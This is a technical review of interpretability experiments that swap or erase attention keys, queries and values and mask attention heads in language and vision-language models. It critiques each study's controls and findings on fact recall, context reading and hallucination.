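The paper also doesn't specify which layers the swap covered, and this can strongly affect the result. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) transplanted the keys and values of one part of the text in Llama 3.1 8B, using short lists of variables and their values. The score for following the donor was 0.46 with all 32 layers and 0.43 with layers 12 to 15 alone, but zero for every other group of layers. If a swap covered only a few layers, "is" could still attend to information about France in the rest, so a high rate of donor answers would be much stronger evidence than 100% from a swap in all layers.

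The value swap's 50% to 90% is more informative because its result is not guaranteed. But the swap does not completely isolate content. After the first swapped layer, the recipient's states contain material from the donor, and the model computes later queries and keys from these altered states unless the program holds them fixed. For this reason, Huang and Liu warn that measuring keys and values separately does not cleanly distinguish where a model attends from what it reads.

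Prompts of equal length can also have their subjects in different positions. "Italy has its capital in" and "The capital of France is" both have five words, but "Italy" comes first and "France" comes fourth. If their values are swapped, a head that attends to the position of "France" would receive the value of "capital". Such mismatches could explain some of the difference between OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, since the two models' tokenizers may produce different sets of pairs.

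### Whether the donor's answer is a hallucination

Dinh and colleagues count "Rome" as a hallucination when the prompt asks for the capital of France. There is some justification for this, since the resulting sentence meets the definition of a factuality hallucination and a user who saw only the text could not tell it from any other confident mistake. The experiment also shows that putting the wrong content in the values is enough to produce such a mistake.

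However, researchers normally use the word for errors a model makes on its own, because it lacks a fact or fails to use one. Here the model received information about Italy and completed the sentence correctly for Italy. "Donor-answer rate" would be a more accurate name for the measure.

The swap also supplies complete content about something else, so it does not create the hypothesis's third case, in which content is missing. Missing and wrong values can have very different effects. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) replaced the values of distant tokens in a long document while keeping their real keys. Zeroing the values raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.82 nats, from 1.919, while using values from the wrong tokens raised it by 2.8 to 3.1 nats. The test covered only one document and concerned reading from context, so the same ratio may not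 hold for stored facts.

A study of natural hallucination would have to start from a model's own errors. If a model completes one wording of a fact correctly and another wrongly, a researcher could copy the subject's values from the successful prompt into the failed one. If this corrected the answer, the original values probably lacked the content. If the correction also required copying the keys, the content may have been present but not retrieved. Yu and colleagues divide errors into early retrieval failures and late extraction failures, which suggests that both outcomes would occur.

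### Why swapping queries is a different test

Swapping queries affects a given recipient differently from swapping keys and values, but Dinh and colleagues did not swap queries because, they write, "swapping Q is the same as swapping KV". If the France prompt receives the Italy prompt's queries, a head still averages the France prompt's values. The answer would probably stay "Paris", since both queries are for a capital. If the France prompt instead receives the Italy prompt's keys and values, the head averages the Italy prompt's values and the answer would be "Rome".

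The claim is true of a single head's output if the two prompts also exchange roles. Giving Italian queries to the France prompt produces the same head output as giving French keys and values to the Italy prompt. But the head adds this output to a different residual stream in each case, and the runs diverge further over several layers. By the argument for the full swap, if the Italy prompt received French keys and values throughout, it would end up computing French queries at "is", whereas a query swap keeps imposing Italian queries.

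A query swap would also test whether queries hold the retrieval cues, a part of the hypothesis that the experiment left out. If they do, replacing the queries in "The capital of France is" with those from "The currency of France is", while keeping the keys and values unchanged, should shift the model's answer towards "the euro".

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) provides evidence that the three vectors have different effects. It swapped vectors between two versions of a model with different final training, in both the OLMo and Tulu families. Queries alone transferred 46% to 57% of the difference between the versions, keys 22% to 45%, and values 21% to 38%. Random shifts of equal length to the queries transferred nothing. Swapping queries and keys together exactly matched the result of swapping the attention weights, as the attention formula requires.

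### The control missing from the key swap

The value result partly controls for general damage, because the hypothesis predicts one particular wrong answer. A damaged model might answer "the" or "London", but it would rarely give the donor prompt's answer. Experimenters still need to measure how often the donor's answer appears without a swap. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) found that it sometimes appeared in unswapped runs, and so reports the increase over that rate. It also swapped in keys and values from an image changed in a way unrelated to the question, which lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

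A swap can lower accuracy for many reasons, so accuracy alone does not show whether the swap transferred the other prompt's answer or damaged the computation. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model solving systems of equations computed intermediate results while processing a row of dots before it answered. Replacing the keys and values of the dots with those from another problem, the donor, changed the answer in 34.7% of 409 pairs, but the new answer was the donor's in only 6.4%, so most of the changes were damage.

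The key swap provides this weaker kind of evidence, because the recipient's answer became less common but no particular answer replaced it. The lack of donor answers does not strongly support the hypothesis, since changing only the keys cannot bring in values from the Italy prompt. The loss of accuracy could reflect a failed search, or a general disturbance from combining queries and keys that the model never computed together in training. *CacheLink* (2026) reports a related problem with moving caches between models. Correcting only the keys or only the values did not reliably help across five tasks, because the effect of each depended on the other.

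How surprising the loss is also depends on how similar the prompts were. "The capital of" has the same keys in the France and Italy prompts because the country comes later, so a swap between prompts that differ only in the country changes only the keys of the country and of "is". If that removed most correct answers, the exact key of "France" would seem important. With differently worded prompts, the donor's keys might have directed attention to the wrong positions.

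Four controls would help to decide between these explanations.

| Replacement keys | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The model's own keys, copied back | Any loss is an error in the code |
| Keys from a rephrased prompt about the same fact | A loss suggests that foreign keys do harm even when they index the right fact |
| Keys from an unrelated prompt of equal length | An equal loss suggests that the content of the donor prompt does not matter |
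| Random keys of equal norm | An equal loss suggests that any disturbance of this size would do |

The most obvious omission is a swap with an unrelated prompt, but that test alone cannot show whether keys are an index, because a model with a working index should also fail when it receives the wrong one. A swap with a rephrased prompt is a better test. If keys are an index, the model should keep most of its accuracy, provided the subject stays in the same position.

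Random keys would usually score close to zero, leaving attention almost evenly spread. They would also disrupt the attention sink. A swap between prompts normally leaves the sink alone because a start marker can attend only to itself, so its keys and values are the same in every prompt. A fair random control would keep the first token's key and match how much attention the swap displaces from the other tokens.

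*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) comes closest to an unrelated-key control. It replaced keys with the most similar ones from a bank of 6,000 that the same model had produced in other contexts. The substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.826 with the originals, yet the transfer score was 0.000, compared with 0.665 with the model's own keys. Even an equal mixture of original and substitute keys scored 0.02 or less. Realistic keys can therefore cause complete failure even when they don't come from a competing fact, so general disturbance is a serious alternative explanation. However, the task involved sharing cached information, and recall of a well-known fact may be less fragile.

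A different key swap could test for a specific wrong answer. Suppose a prompt reads "Anna lives in Lyon. Ben lives in Oslo. Anna lives in". If a researcher exchanged the keys of "Lyon" and "Oslo" but left their values in place, a head that finds Anna's city by its key should now copy "Oslo". General damage should not favour that answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used a similarly precise method for image tokens in a vision-language model. It recomputed one head's attention scores with keys from another image, left that head's values and all other heads unchanged, and repeated every patch on random sets of heads.

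### Other experiments that separate keys from values

Several other experiments support the idea that values carry content. *Copying Before Suppression* replaced only the values of selected heads at the first mention of a name with those from a donor prompt. This lowered the logit of the original name and raised that of the donor's name. The architecture did not guarantee this result, because the swap affected only one position and the selected heads.

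Huang and Liu compared keys and values directly, using a preference rather than a fact. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, and an edit to one feed-forward neuron changed its answer from 17 to 15. They then swapped cached keys, values or both between the edited and unedited runs, at one position in two layers. Values accounted for about 54% of the edit's effect on the choice between 7 and 5 as the second digit, keys for about 14%, and both together for about 68%. Values therefore made up just under 80% of the combined effect, narrowly missing the threshold for dominance that Huang and Liu had set in advance. The detailed results come from a single prompt, chosen because its answer was easy to change.

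Their measurements also show a weakness of first-word matching, which can register one logit shift and miss another of almost the same size. Inserting the edited keys and values into the normal run lowered the logit difference between 7 and 5 from 0.390 to 0.104, but the answer stayed 17. The reverse swap raised the difference from −0.030 to 0.257 and restored 17. A model in Dinh and colleagues' experiment could likewise have a low donor-answer rate because it favored its original answers more strongly, even if its values carried just as much content.

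In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between answering from a document and recalling facts stored in their parameters. In one test, the document stated that the capital of France is Tokyo. They took the average difference in value vectors between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, and added or subtracted it while the model read the question and answered. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this switched 51% to 85% of answers to the other source, even though the instructions favoured the original one. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 4.1% of answers in all but one setting, where they switched 24%.

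They also asked models of 7 to 32 billion parameters whether an answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. Transplanting the keys and values of the question and answer from a run with identical words but a different type of document reversed the reply in every eligible case. Transplants from a run with the same type of document never did, so copying a cache was not disruptive in itself. In the two smaller models, they repeated the transplant but kept the recipient's original components along the directions that distinguish the two sources. Keeping these components in both keys and values reduced reversals from 100% to about 1% or less. Keeping them in values alone was less effective, which suggests that the transplanted keys also carried some information about the source, rather than only locating content held in the values.

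## Erasing parts of keys, queries and values

Erasing a vector, by replacing it with zeros or an average, tests whether a model can work without it. A swap instead replaces the vector with one from another real prompt. Researchers have erased the keys of selected words, single entries of queries and keys, and the values of parts of an image.

### Zeroing the keys of keywords

After their swaps, Dinh and colleagues tested what the retrieval cues in their theory might be. They proposed that the cues are keywords, words closely tied to one remembered text. If so, a model that has memorised *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* should recite it less well without the keys of "Alice" and "dormouse".

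They used the same seven models and cut books from Project Gutenberg into passages, each with a 512-token prompt and the 40 tokens that follow it. They kept the passages where the model's continuation of the prompt had a ROUGE-L recall of 1. This left 240 passages from four books for GPT-NeoX and about 2,900 from twelve books for Llama 3.1. The passages started only 30 tokens apart, so neighbouring prompts shared most of their text and there were far fewer independent tests than passages.

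Reciting a book also differs from completing "The capital of France is" because the prompt already contains a page or more of the story. The model can copy a character's name from the prompt while taking the rest of the sentence from memory, so the task mixes parametric recall with context reading. Every passage starts with a perfect score, so a disturbance can lower the score but not raise it. One wrong word early in the continuation may be enough to lead the model away from the original text.

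The experiment had four steps.

1. GPT-4o, a commercial language model, listed 20 distinctive expressions from each book.
2. For every head, Dinh and colleagues averaged the keys of these expressions. They ranked the heads, and the single entries of the keys, by how large the averages were.
3. From the words that most strongly activated the top entries, they made their own list of 20 keywords.
4. They zeroed the keys of every keyword in the prompt, but only in the top-ranked heads.

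They edited one head in Llama 3.1, two each in Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, three in Llama 2 13B and four in GPT-NeoX. If a model's first head ranked near the top, they replaced it with the next one, because earlier research suggested that the first head passes information to later heads and has no specific role in memory. In OLMo 2 they edited all heads in all layers.

For comparison, they also zeroed the keys of GPT-4o's expressions and those of 20 words chosen by LXT, a method that traces a model's output back through its layers to the input tokens that contributed most. The lists for *Alice*, made with Llama 2 7B, show how different the three methods are.

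| Source of the keywords | Examples | Effect across the models |
|---|---|---|
| LXT | be, had, in, she | Largest loss of recall, with clear damage to fluency |
| Key activation | dormouse, mushroom, timidly | Second-largest loss of recall |
| GPT-4o | rabbit-hole, duchess, lobster quadrille | Smallest loss of recall |

Dinh and colleagues plot these results without giving the numbers, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. LXT's keywords caused the largest drops in ROUGE-L recall and in BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meaning of two texts. But the output also became more repetitive, and its MAUVE score fell. In the Llama 2 models, the effect on repetition varied widely between passages, and fluency seems to have collapsed almost completely for some passages.

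This is probably because LXT's list is mostly common words. Suppose its 20 words make up 12% of a 400-word prompt, while the dormouse and the mushroom appear three times each. LXT's edit then erases the keys of 48 words, and the other edit erases six. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that common words make the edit larger. A model that loses access to "had", "in" and "she" may recite badly because it can no longer write a normal sentence, so LXT's edit provides the weakest evidence about memory even though it reduces recall the most.

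### Whether the random tokens were a fair comparison

As a control, Dinh and colleagues zeroed the keys of random non-keyword tokens, as many in each passage as there were keywords. In most models, recall fell further when they zeroed the keys of keywords. They report matching the two sets only in number, and do not say whether a keyword that occurs five times counts once or five times. If it counts once, the control also zeroed too few tokens.

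They do not describe matching the randomly chosen tokens for frequency. A random draw from a page of prose mostly picks punctuation, word endings and words such as "the", which give little information about what comes next. "Dormouse" is rare, and it narrows down the rest of the sentence considerably. A fairer control would use words that are equally rare but not tied to the book, such as "cupboard". If erasing those did as much harm, the model would depend on uncommon words in general, which is less surprising than depending on a special set of cues for each remembered text.

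Another problem is that keywords and random tokens may receive different amounts of attention. If a head gives 10% of its attention to "dormouse" and 0.5% to a comma, removing the first displaces 20 times as much attention as removing the second. Dinh and colleagues probably made this mismatch worse by picking heads in which keywords have large keys. Suppose "Alice" scores 4 in such a head and a random token scores 1. Zeroing a key makes its score 0, so the exponential that enters the softmax falls from 54.6 to 1 for "Alice" but only from 2.7 to 1 for the random token.

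There is no comparison with random heads. If zeroing the keys of "Alice" in two randomly chosen heads did equal harm, key activation would not be a useful way to find heads involved in memory. The ranking also does not account for queries. A large key entry raises a token's attention score only if the matching query entry is large and has the same sign, so a head can have large keys for "Alice" without attending to the name.

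In both Llama 2 models, recall was nearly the same for all three lists of keywords, and Dinh and colleagues name these models as exceptions to the finding that keywords do more harm than random tokens. They attribute this to Llama 2's small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of Llama 3.1's, but did not test the explanation. The two models also share their training data and design, either of which could explain the result instead.

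The other exception, OLMo 2, gave the clearest contrast. Zeroing keywords in all its heads sharply reduced recall, while zeroing random tokens had little effect. Dinh and colleagues conclude that OLMo 2 relies almost entirely on keywords to retrieve memories. The small effect of the random edit shows that the model can tolerate losing some keys in every head. However, the result cannot support the choice of heads, because all of them were edited, and the concerns about frequency and attention still fully apply. Dinh and colleagues also do not explain why only this model received the larger edit. Editing a few heads may have had little effect on it, but they report no such test.

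Even a well-matched control would not rule out the simpler explanation that erasing the keys of "Alice" impairs copying rather than recall. A story about Alice keeps repeating her name, and attention heads that copy earlier names help a model predict it. Hindering that copying would lower ROUGE-L even if the model's memory of the book were intact. Scoring only the words that do not appear in the prompt would help to separate the two effects.

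### Massive values in queries and keys

Jin and colleagues erased much smaller parts, single entries of query and key vectors. In many models, a few of these entries are far larger than the rest. To define them, Jin and colleagues first measured the size of each entry over the whole prompt. For entry $d$ of head $h$ over $S$ tokens, this is

$$M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{S} Q_{s,h,d}^2}$$

They call an entry a massive value if its $M_{h,d}$ is more than five times the average over all entries in the same head. The same definition applies to keys.

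Massive values appear at similar places in different heads, from the first layer onwards. Jin and colleagues found them in the queries and keys of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and other models with rotary position encoding. They did not find the pattern in the value vectors, which these models do not rotate, or in GPT-2, OPT and other models without rotary encoding. Within a query or key, the massive values lie mainly among the entries that rotate slowly. These entries change little from one position to the next, so Jin and colleagues argue that they carry meaning more than position.

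Massive values could also affect Dinh and colleagues' ranking of key entries. They found that one entry in each model ranked far above the others across different books, and took this as a sign that it encodes keywords. But an entry that is huge for nearly every token will come first for any list of words. Their score also exaggerates the lead, because it gives 1 point for first place and half a point for second, however close the two are. Repeating the ranking with random words would show whether the entry responds specifically to keywords.

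To test what massive values do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry of each token's query and key in every head with the average over the whole layer's queries or keys, only during prefill. This rule is slightly broader than the definition of a massive value, since a head without one also loses its largest entry. As a control, they replaced the smallest entries instead.

The tasks fall into two groups. The first depends on information in the prompt and includes school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQUA), film reviews that the model must judge as positive or negative (IMDB), and passkey retrieval, where the model must find a number hidden in filler text. The second group tests stored facts. The Cities dataset contains statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and four smaller sets of 200 questions cover sports, art, technology and celebrities. The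 table gives accuracy in percent before and after the edit, and the chance column gives the approximate accuracy of guessing.

| Task | Chance | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 81.3 → 15.1 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA | 20 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 63.8 → 16.5 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey, up to 128 tokens | 0 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey, up to 256 tokens | 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
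| Passkey, up to 1,024 tokens | 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| IMDB | 50 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 50 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 50 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Art | 50 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 68.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 50 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 81.0 → 72.0 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
| Celebrity | 50 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 92.5 → 82.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

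Replacing the smallest entries changed each of these scores by at most 3 percentage points. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are critical for reading information from the context but matter much less for recalling knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

### Chance levels and broken output

The chance column makes the contrast smaller. Every factual question in these tests has two possible answers, true or false or yes or no, so a model that knows nothing can still score about 50%. A fairer measure is the share of the accuracy above chance that the model loses:

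$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{edited}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

For Llama3-8B on Cities, this is 11.2/49.4, or 23%. On the art questions it is 29.5/43.5, or 68%. Across the three models and five factual sets, the loss ranges from 23% to 68%, so erasing massive values also substantially harmed factual recall. The loss on GSM8K is larger, at 81% to 95%.

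The IMDB scores have the opposite problem. Llama3-8B got 11% and Gemma2-9B 1.8%, but a model that could no longer understand the reviews would still get about half of them right by guessing "positive" or "negative". Unless the models systematically reversed their answers, most of their outputs cannot have been valid answers. If Llama3-8B's valid answers were only guesses, about 22% of its outputs were valid.

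The examples Jin and colleagues print support this explanation. Gemma replied to one prompt with "It seems like you're exploring the idea of making a movie!" and offered to help. One Llama output was a film review that ended with an instruction to judge it. Another only restated the task. The models may well have failed to read the prompt, but these outputs are not evidence that they misjudged the review. On AQUA, which has five options per question, Llama3-8B scored less than half of what guessing would give, so many of its answers were probably invalid too. Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B came closer to chance.

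Jin and colleagues measured perplexity and diversity, the share of two-word sequences in the outputs that are distinct. For IMDB, Llama's perplexity rose from 8.4 to 112.6, and Gemma's diversity fell from 0.81 to 0.09. Each of Gemma's answers need not have been repetitive, because they calculate diversity over all outputs together, and giving the same reply to every review would also lower it. They report neither measure for the factual questions, so we can't compare the damage to fluency in the two groups. They also did not compare the logits of "positive" and "negative" at the first answer token, which would show whether the model could still tell good reviews from bad ones.

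One output repeated a phrase about divisibility over and over but had a perplexity of only 2.99. Jin and colleagues added a readability score, based on human and GPT-4 judgements, to catch such cases. But one of the outputs they describe as unreadable is a well-formed offer to discuss philosophy or science instead, so the score seems to measure relevance as well as fluency.

The two groups of tasks differ in more than where the knowledge comes from. The factual prompts are short and need a one-word reply, whereas a film review is much longer and a mathematics problem takes several reasoning steps, each of which can go wrong. Length is unlikely to explain everything, because a further test with very short prompts gave a similar result. The models were given two inequalities, such as A > B and B > C, and had to compare A and C. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.03, and Mistral-7B's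 from 0.59 to 0.12. With three options to choose from, both scores are again far below chance and probably reflect broken output.

A model is unlikely to retrieve a passkey by chance, so passkey retrieval is the clearest evidence that the edit stops a model from copying information out of a prompt. There is no equally demanding test of stored facts. "Which country is Łódź in?" would be harder to guess than a true-or-false question because it has many possible answers. A model could fail it after the edit and still judge correctly that Łódź is not in the Dominican Republic.

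### The size of the control edit

Replacing the smallest entries is a weak control because it can change the vector far less than replacing the largest ones. In an invented query with 128 entries, where one is 10 and the rest are 0.5, the mean is 0.574. Replacing the large entry with the mean changes that entry by 9.426, while replacing a small one changes it by 0.074, so the first edit is 127 times as large. Jin and colleagues also replaced up to 20 of the smallest entries at once, again with little effect. In the invented query, replacing 20 small entries moves the vector by 0.33, which is 1/28 as far as replacing the large one. Replacing all 127 small entries would still move it less than a tenth as far.

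The control edits are so much smaller than the others that they show only that very small edits are harmless. The real control may have been somewhat stronger than the example suggests, because the paper's formula picks the lowest entry, counting negative numbers as lower than zero, and replacing a large negative entry would change it by much more than 0.074.

Jin and colleagues also tried other replacement values. In Llama3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4.0% when they replaced massive values with the mean, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum. Similar results are expected, because all three replacements remove the large entry. In Gemma2-9B, they also used the maximum, and accuracy stayed at 81.4% when it replaced small entries. If the maximum is the largest value in the layer, this edit would move the vector about as far as erasing a massive value, which would be good evidence that the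 location of a change matters as well as its size. But they do not define the maximum, and replacing massive values with it cut accuracy to 14.7%, almost the same as zeroing them (14.3%), even though it should make these entries larger. The experiment needs a clearer description before it can settle whether location matters.

The distance a vector moves is also an imperfect measure of perturbation strength, because the effect on attention is what matters. If every key in the prompt had the same massive entry, it would shift all of a query's scores equally, and erasing it would leave attention unchanged, however large the entry was. The severe damage in these experiments suggests that massive entries differ between tokens. They may help distinguish the attention sink from other tokens, in which case erasing them would redistribute attention across the prompt. $M_{h,d}$ sums over all tokens,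 so it can't reveal such differences. Measuring how much attention the passkey receives before and after the edit would directly test whether attention is redistributed.

### Conflicting facts, other models and quantisation

A test with misleading prompts better supports the distinction between context reading and recall. Jin and colleagues added false statements to the Cities questions, for example that geographical knowledge had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, and then asked whether New York was still a city in the United States. The intact Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were right about half the time. Without their massive values, both did clearly better than chance.

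General damage should lower accuracy, so an improvement is hard to explain unless the edited models ignored some of the misleading text and relied on what they had learned in training. The question format also stayed the same, which removes several differences between the two groups of tasks. However, the intact models may not have been making mistakes. A user who writes that the facts have changed may want an answer that accepts the change, and by that standard the edit made the models worse.

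The results are less clear for models without rotary encoding. The same edit lowered the accuracy of Jamba-1.5-mini, a hybrid model, from 72.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K and from 96.5% to 75.2% on Cities. Jin and colleagues note that both abilities suffered, but after allowing for chance, the loss is larger for stored facts (46%) than for mathematics (31%), the opposite of the pattern in models with rotary encoding. OPT-2.7B lost 61% of its above-chance accuracy on Cities, but it solved only 5% of the mathematics problems before the edit, so its fall to 2% is not very informative. If large query and key entries were used to read context in every transformer, Jamba should have shown the same pattern as Llama. The contrast fits Jin and colleagues' view that rotary encoding separates the two functions, though Jamba also differs from Llama in many other ways.

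They also looked for the same distinction in quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They compared three methods on Llama3-8B. AWQ protects the weights that matter most for the model's activations. SmoothQuant rescales activations and weights so that very large activations are easier to round. GPTQ does not treat massive values specially.

With AWQ and SmoothQuant, the model performed well on all tasks. With GPTQ, its accuracy on GSM8K and AQUA dropped to about 75% of the original level, while its accuracy on Cities, sports and celebrities hardly changed. This agrees with the erasure results, and engineers accept this kind of disturbance in practice.

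However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of massive values, because the three methods round different numbers in different ways and affect more than queries and keys. Small errors also matter more in a calculation with several steps than in a choice between true and false, so GPTQ might affect mathematics first even if massive values had no special role. A more direct test would compare ordinary GPTQ with a version that keeps the massive entries at full precision. If protecting those entries restored the lost accuracy, and protecting the same number of other entries did not, rounding the massive values would be the likely cause of the loss.

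### Replacing the values of image tokens

*Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) uses better-matched controls to study values in vision-language models. In these models, a separate transformer called a vision encoder turns patches of an image into vectors for the language model to read. The paper examines object hallucination, in which a caption mentions something that is not in the picture. This is a faithfulness hallucination, so the results concern reading from an image and not recall of stored facts.

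In the middle layers of the encoder, attention concentrates on a few patches. Kim and colleagues took the 25% of patches that received the least attention and replaced their values in these layers with the image's average value. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 45.0% to 30.8%. The F1 score, which measures how well the objects in a caption match those in the image, barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.1.

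They then applied the same replacement, in the same layers, to an equal number of other patches.

| Patches with replaced values | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 13.3% |
| Least attended 25% | 30.8% | 9.6% |
| Random 25% | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| Most attended 25% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing the values of random patches achieved 5.4 of the 14.2 percentage points of improvement, so over a third of the effect did not depend on choosing the least attended patches. The other 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 12.0) came from choosing those patches. In earlier and later layers, the least attended patches had no clear advantage over random ones.

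The controls match the number of patches but not how far each value moves. This matters less than in the experiments on keys, because a change to a value affects the head output in proportion to the attention that value receives. Among changes of similar length, those to the least attended values should therefore have the smallest direct effect, yet they reduced hallucination the most. Kim and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, amplifying the contribution of the least attended patches, and this time matched the size of the disturbance. When they doubled the contribution, the share of captions with hallucinations was 5.7 percentage points higher than after an equally large amplification of random patches, and 12.6 points higher than after one of the most attended patches.

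A further test suggests that the replacement does not simply make the model mention fewer objects. Kim and colleagues kept the original captions fixed and recalculated the probability of each object word after the replacement. The average log-probability fell by 0.156 for hallucinated objects and by 0.020 for real ones, equivalent to drops in probability of about 14% and 2%.

The benefit depends on the model and on how many patches are replaced. Replacing 40% of the patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced the share of captions with hallucinations to 22.6%, but it also reduced F1 to 69.1. Replacing the usual 25% reduced the share of captions with hallucinations only from 31.4% to 29.8% in Qwen-2.5-VL and from 28.6% to 27.8% in InternVL-2.5, which are net differences of eight and four captions on 500 images.

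## Removing whole heads and attention layers

Erasing a key or a value changes part of what an attention head does. Switching off the head removes everything it writes, at every token. If $o_h$ is the weighted average of values in head $h$, and $W_O^{h}$ is that head's part of the output projection, the attention layer's output becomes

$$a = \sum_h m_h\, o_h W_O^{h}$$

where $m_h$ is 0 for the heads that the researcher removes and 1 for all others. Papers usually call this masking a head. It avoids two complications of zeroing keys. A removed head cannot end up attending to a token more strongly than before, and in a model with grouped keys the edit affects one query head instead of several. In return, the experiment doesn't show whether the head's queries, keys or values were responsible for its effect.

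### Retrieval heads

Some heads seem to specialise in copying from the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, named them retrieval heads and devised a score for finding them. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's strongest attention falls on that same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ gets credit for, then

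$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head with credit for six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten different depths. They set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, about 3% to 6% of heads met it, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Scores in models trained further for chat or for longer texts correlated with those in their base models at above 0.8. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same criterion.

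The score depends only on where a head attends, not on what it writes to the residual stream. A head can get full credit for attending to the right token even if it adds only a tiny vector, and a head that helps to locate the needle by attending to a neighbouring word gets no credit. Masking the heads is therefore a necessary second step.

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest scores, every model's result on the needle test fell below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich and leave out the park. With more heads masked, it produced faithfulness hallucinations, which are fluent sentences that the text does not support, such as that the best thing to do is to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

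In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% and 23.1% in two settings, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, neither kind of masking made much difference when the model answered immediately, but masking retrieval heads lowered scores considerably when the model first wrote out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that immediate answers come mainly from knowledge in the feed-forward layers, whereas written reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question.

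### Reading and recall in Llama 3

In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this contrast by measuring context reading and parametric recall separately. They ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama3-8B-Instruct by retrieval score and masked the top 10, 20 and so on up to 100, as well as random sets of the same sizes. Only the first 40 to 50 heads pass the threshold of 0.1, and the hundredth scores 0.045, so the largest top-ranked sets include many heads that rarely copy anything.

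The hardest reading test is NQ-Swap, which gives the model a document with the true answer replaced by another name. The model has to give the answer in the document, even if it remembers a different one. The open-book version of NQ-Open provides an unaltered document, and the closed-book version provides none. MuSiQue asks questions that require several facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard deviations for the random sets.

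| Task | No heads masked | 10 retrieval heads | 10 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, with document | 60.62 | 42.92 | 61.39 ± 0.24 | 39.02 | 54.71 ± 5.34 |
| NQ-Open, with document | 69.68 | 64.26 | 69.45 ± 0.46 | 56.61 | 66.54 ± 0.91 |
| MuSiQue, with documents | 58.83 | 51.47 | 59.25 ± 0.53 | 38.85 | 48.34 ± 5.71 |
| TriviaQA, no document | 56.58 | 55.77 | 56.17 ± 0.03 | 52.56 | 47.04 ± 5.17 |
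| NQ-Open, no document | 29.04 | 28.81 | 29.27 ± 0.10 | 26.25 | 23.96 ± 1.84 |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The table leaves out PopQA because the preprint gives two baselines for it, 26.64 and 21.10. Nine of its ten averages for random heads also match those in a table about a different experiment, so at least one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

The effect on reading is large and selective. Masking the top ten heads, less than 1% of the total, lowered the score on NQ-Swap by 17.7 percentage points, while masking ten random heads did not lower it. The loss on NQ-Open with a document was only 5.4 points. One likely reason is that the document and the model's memory usually agree there. A model that reads badly can then still answer some NQ-Open questions from memory, but remembering the true answer doesn't help on NQ-Swap.

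Gema and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points, while masking 100 random heads lowered it by 9.5. In both cases, accuracy fell almost linearly as more heads were masked, with correlations of −0.98 for retrieval heads and −0.97 for random heads. The steady decline therefore comes from losing more and more heads, whichever they are. Without the random control, a reader could reasonably have concluded that retrieval heads fetch facts from the model's memory as well as from the prompt.

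The result also does not show that retrieval heads matter less for recall than other heads, because the score of 52.56 after removing them is only about one standard deviation above the average for random heads. That standard deviation jumped from 1.6 points at 70 heads to 5.8 at 80, perhaps because one of the random sets began to include heads that are necessary for processing almost any text. A control that matched the retrieval heads' layers as well as their number would have shown whether such heads explain the gap.

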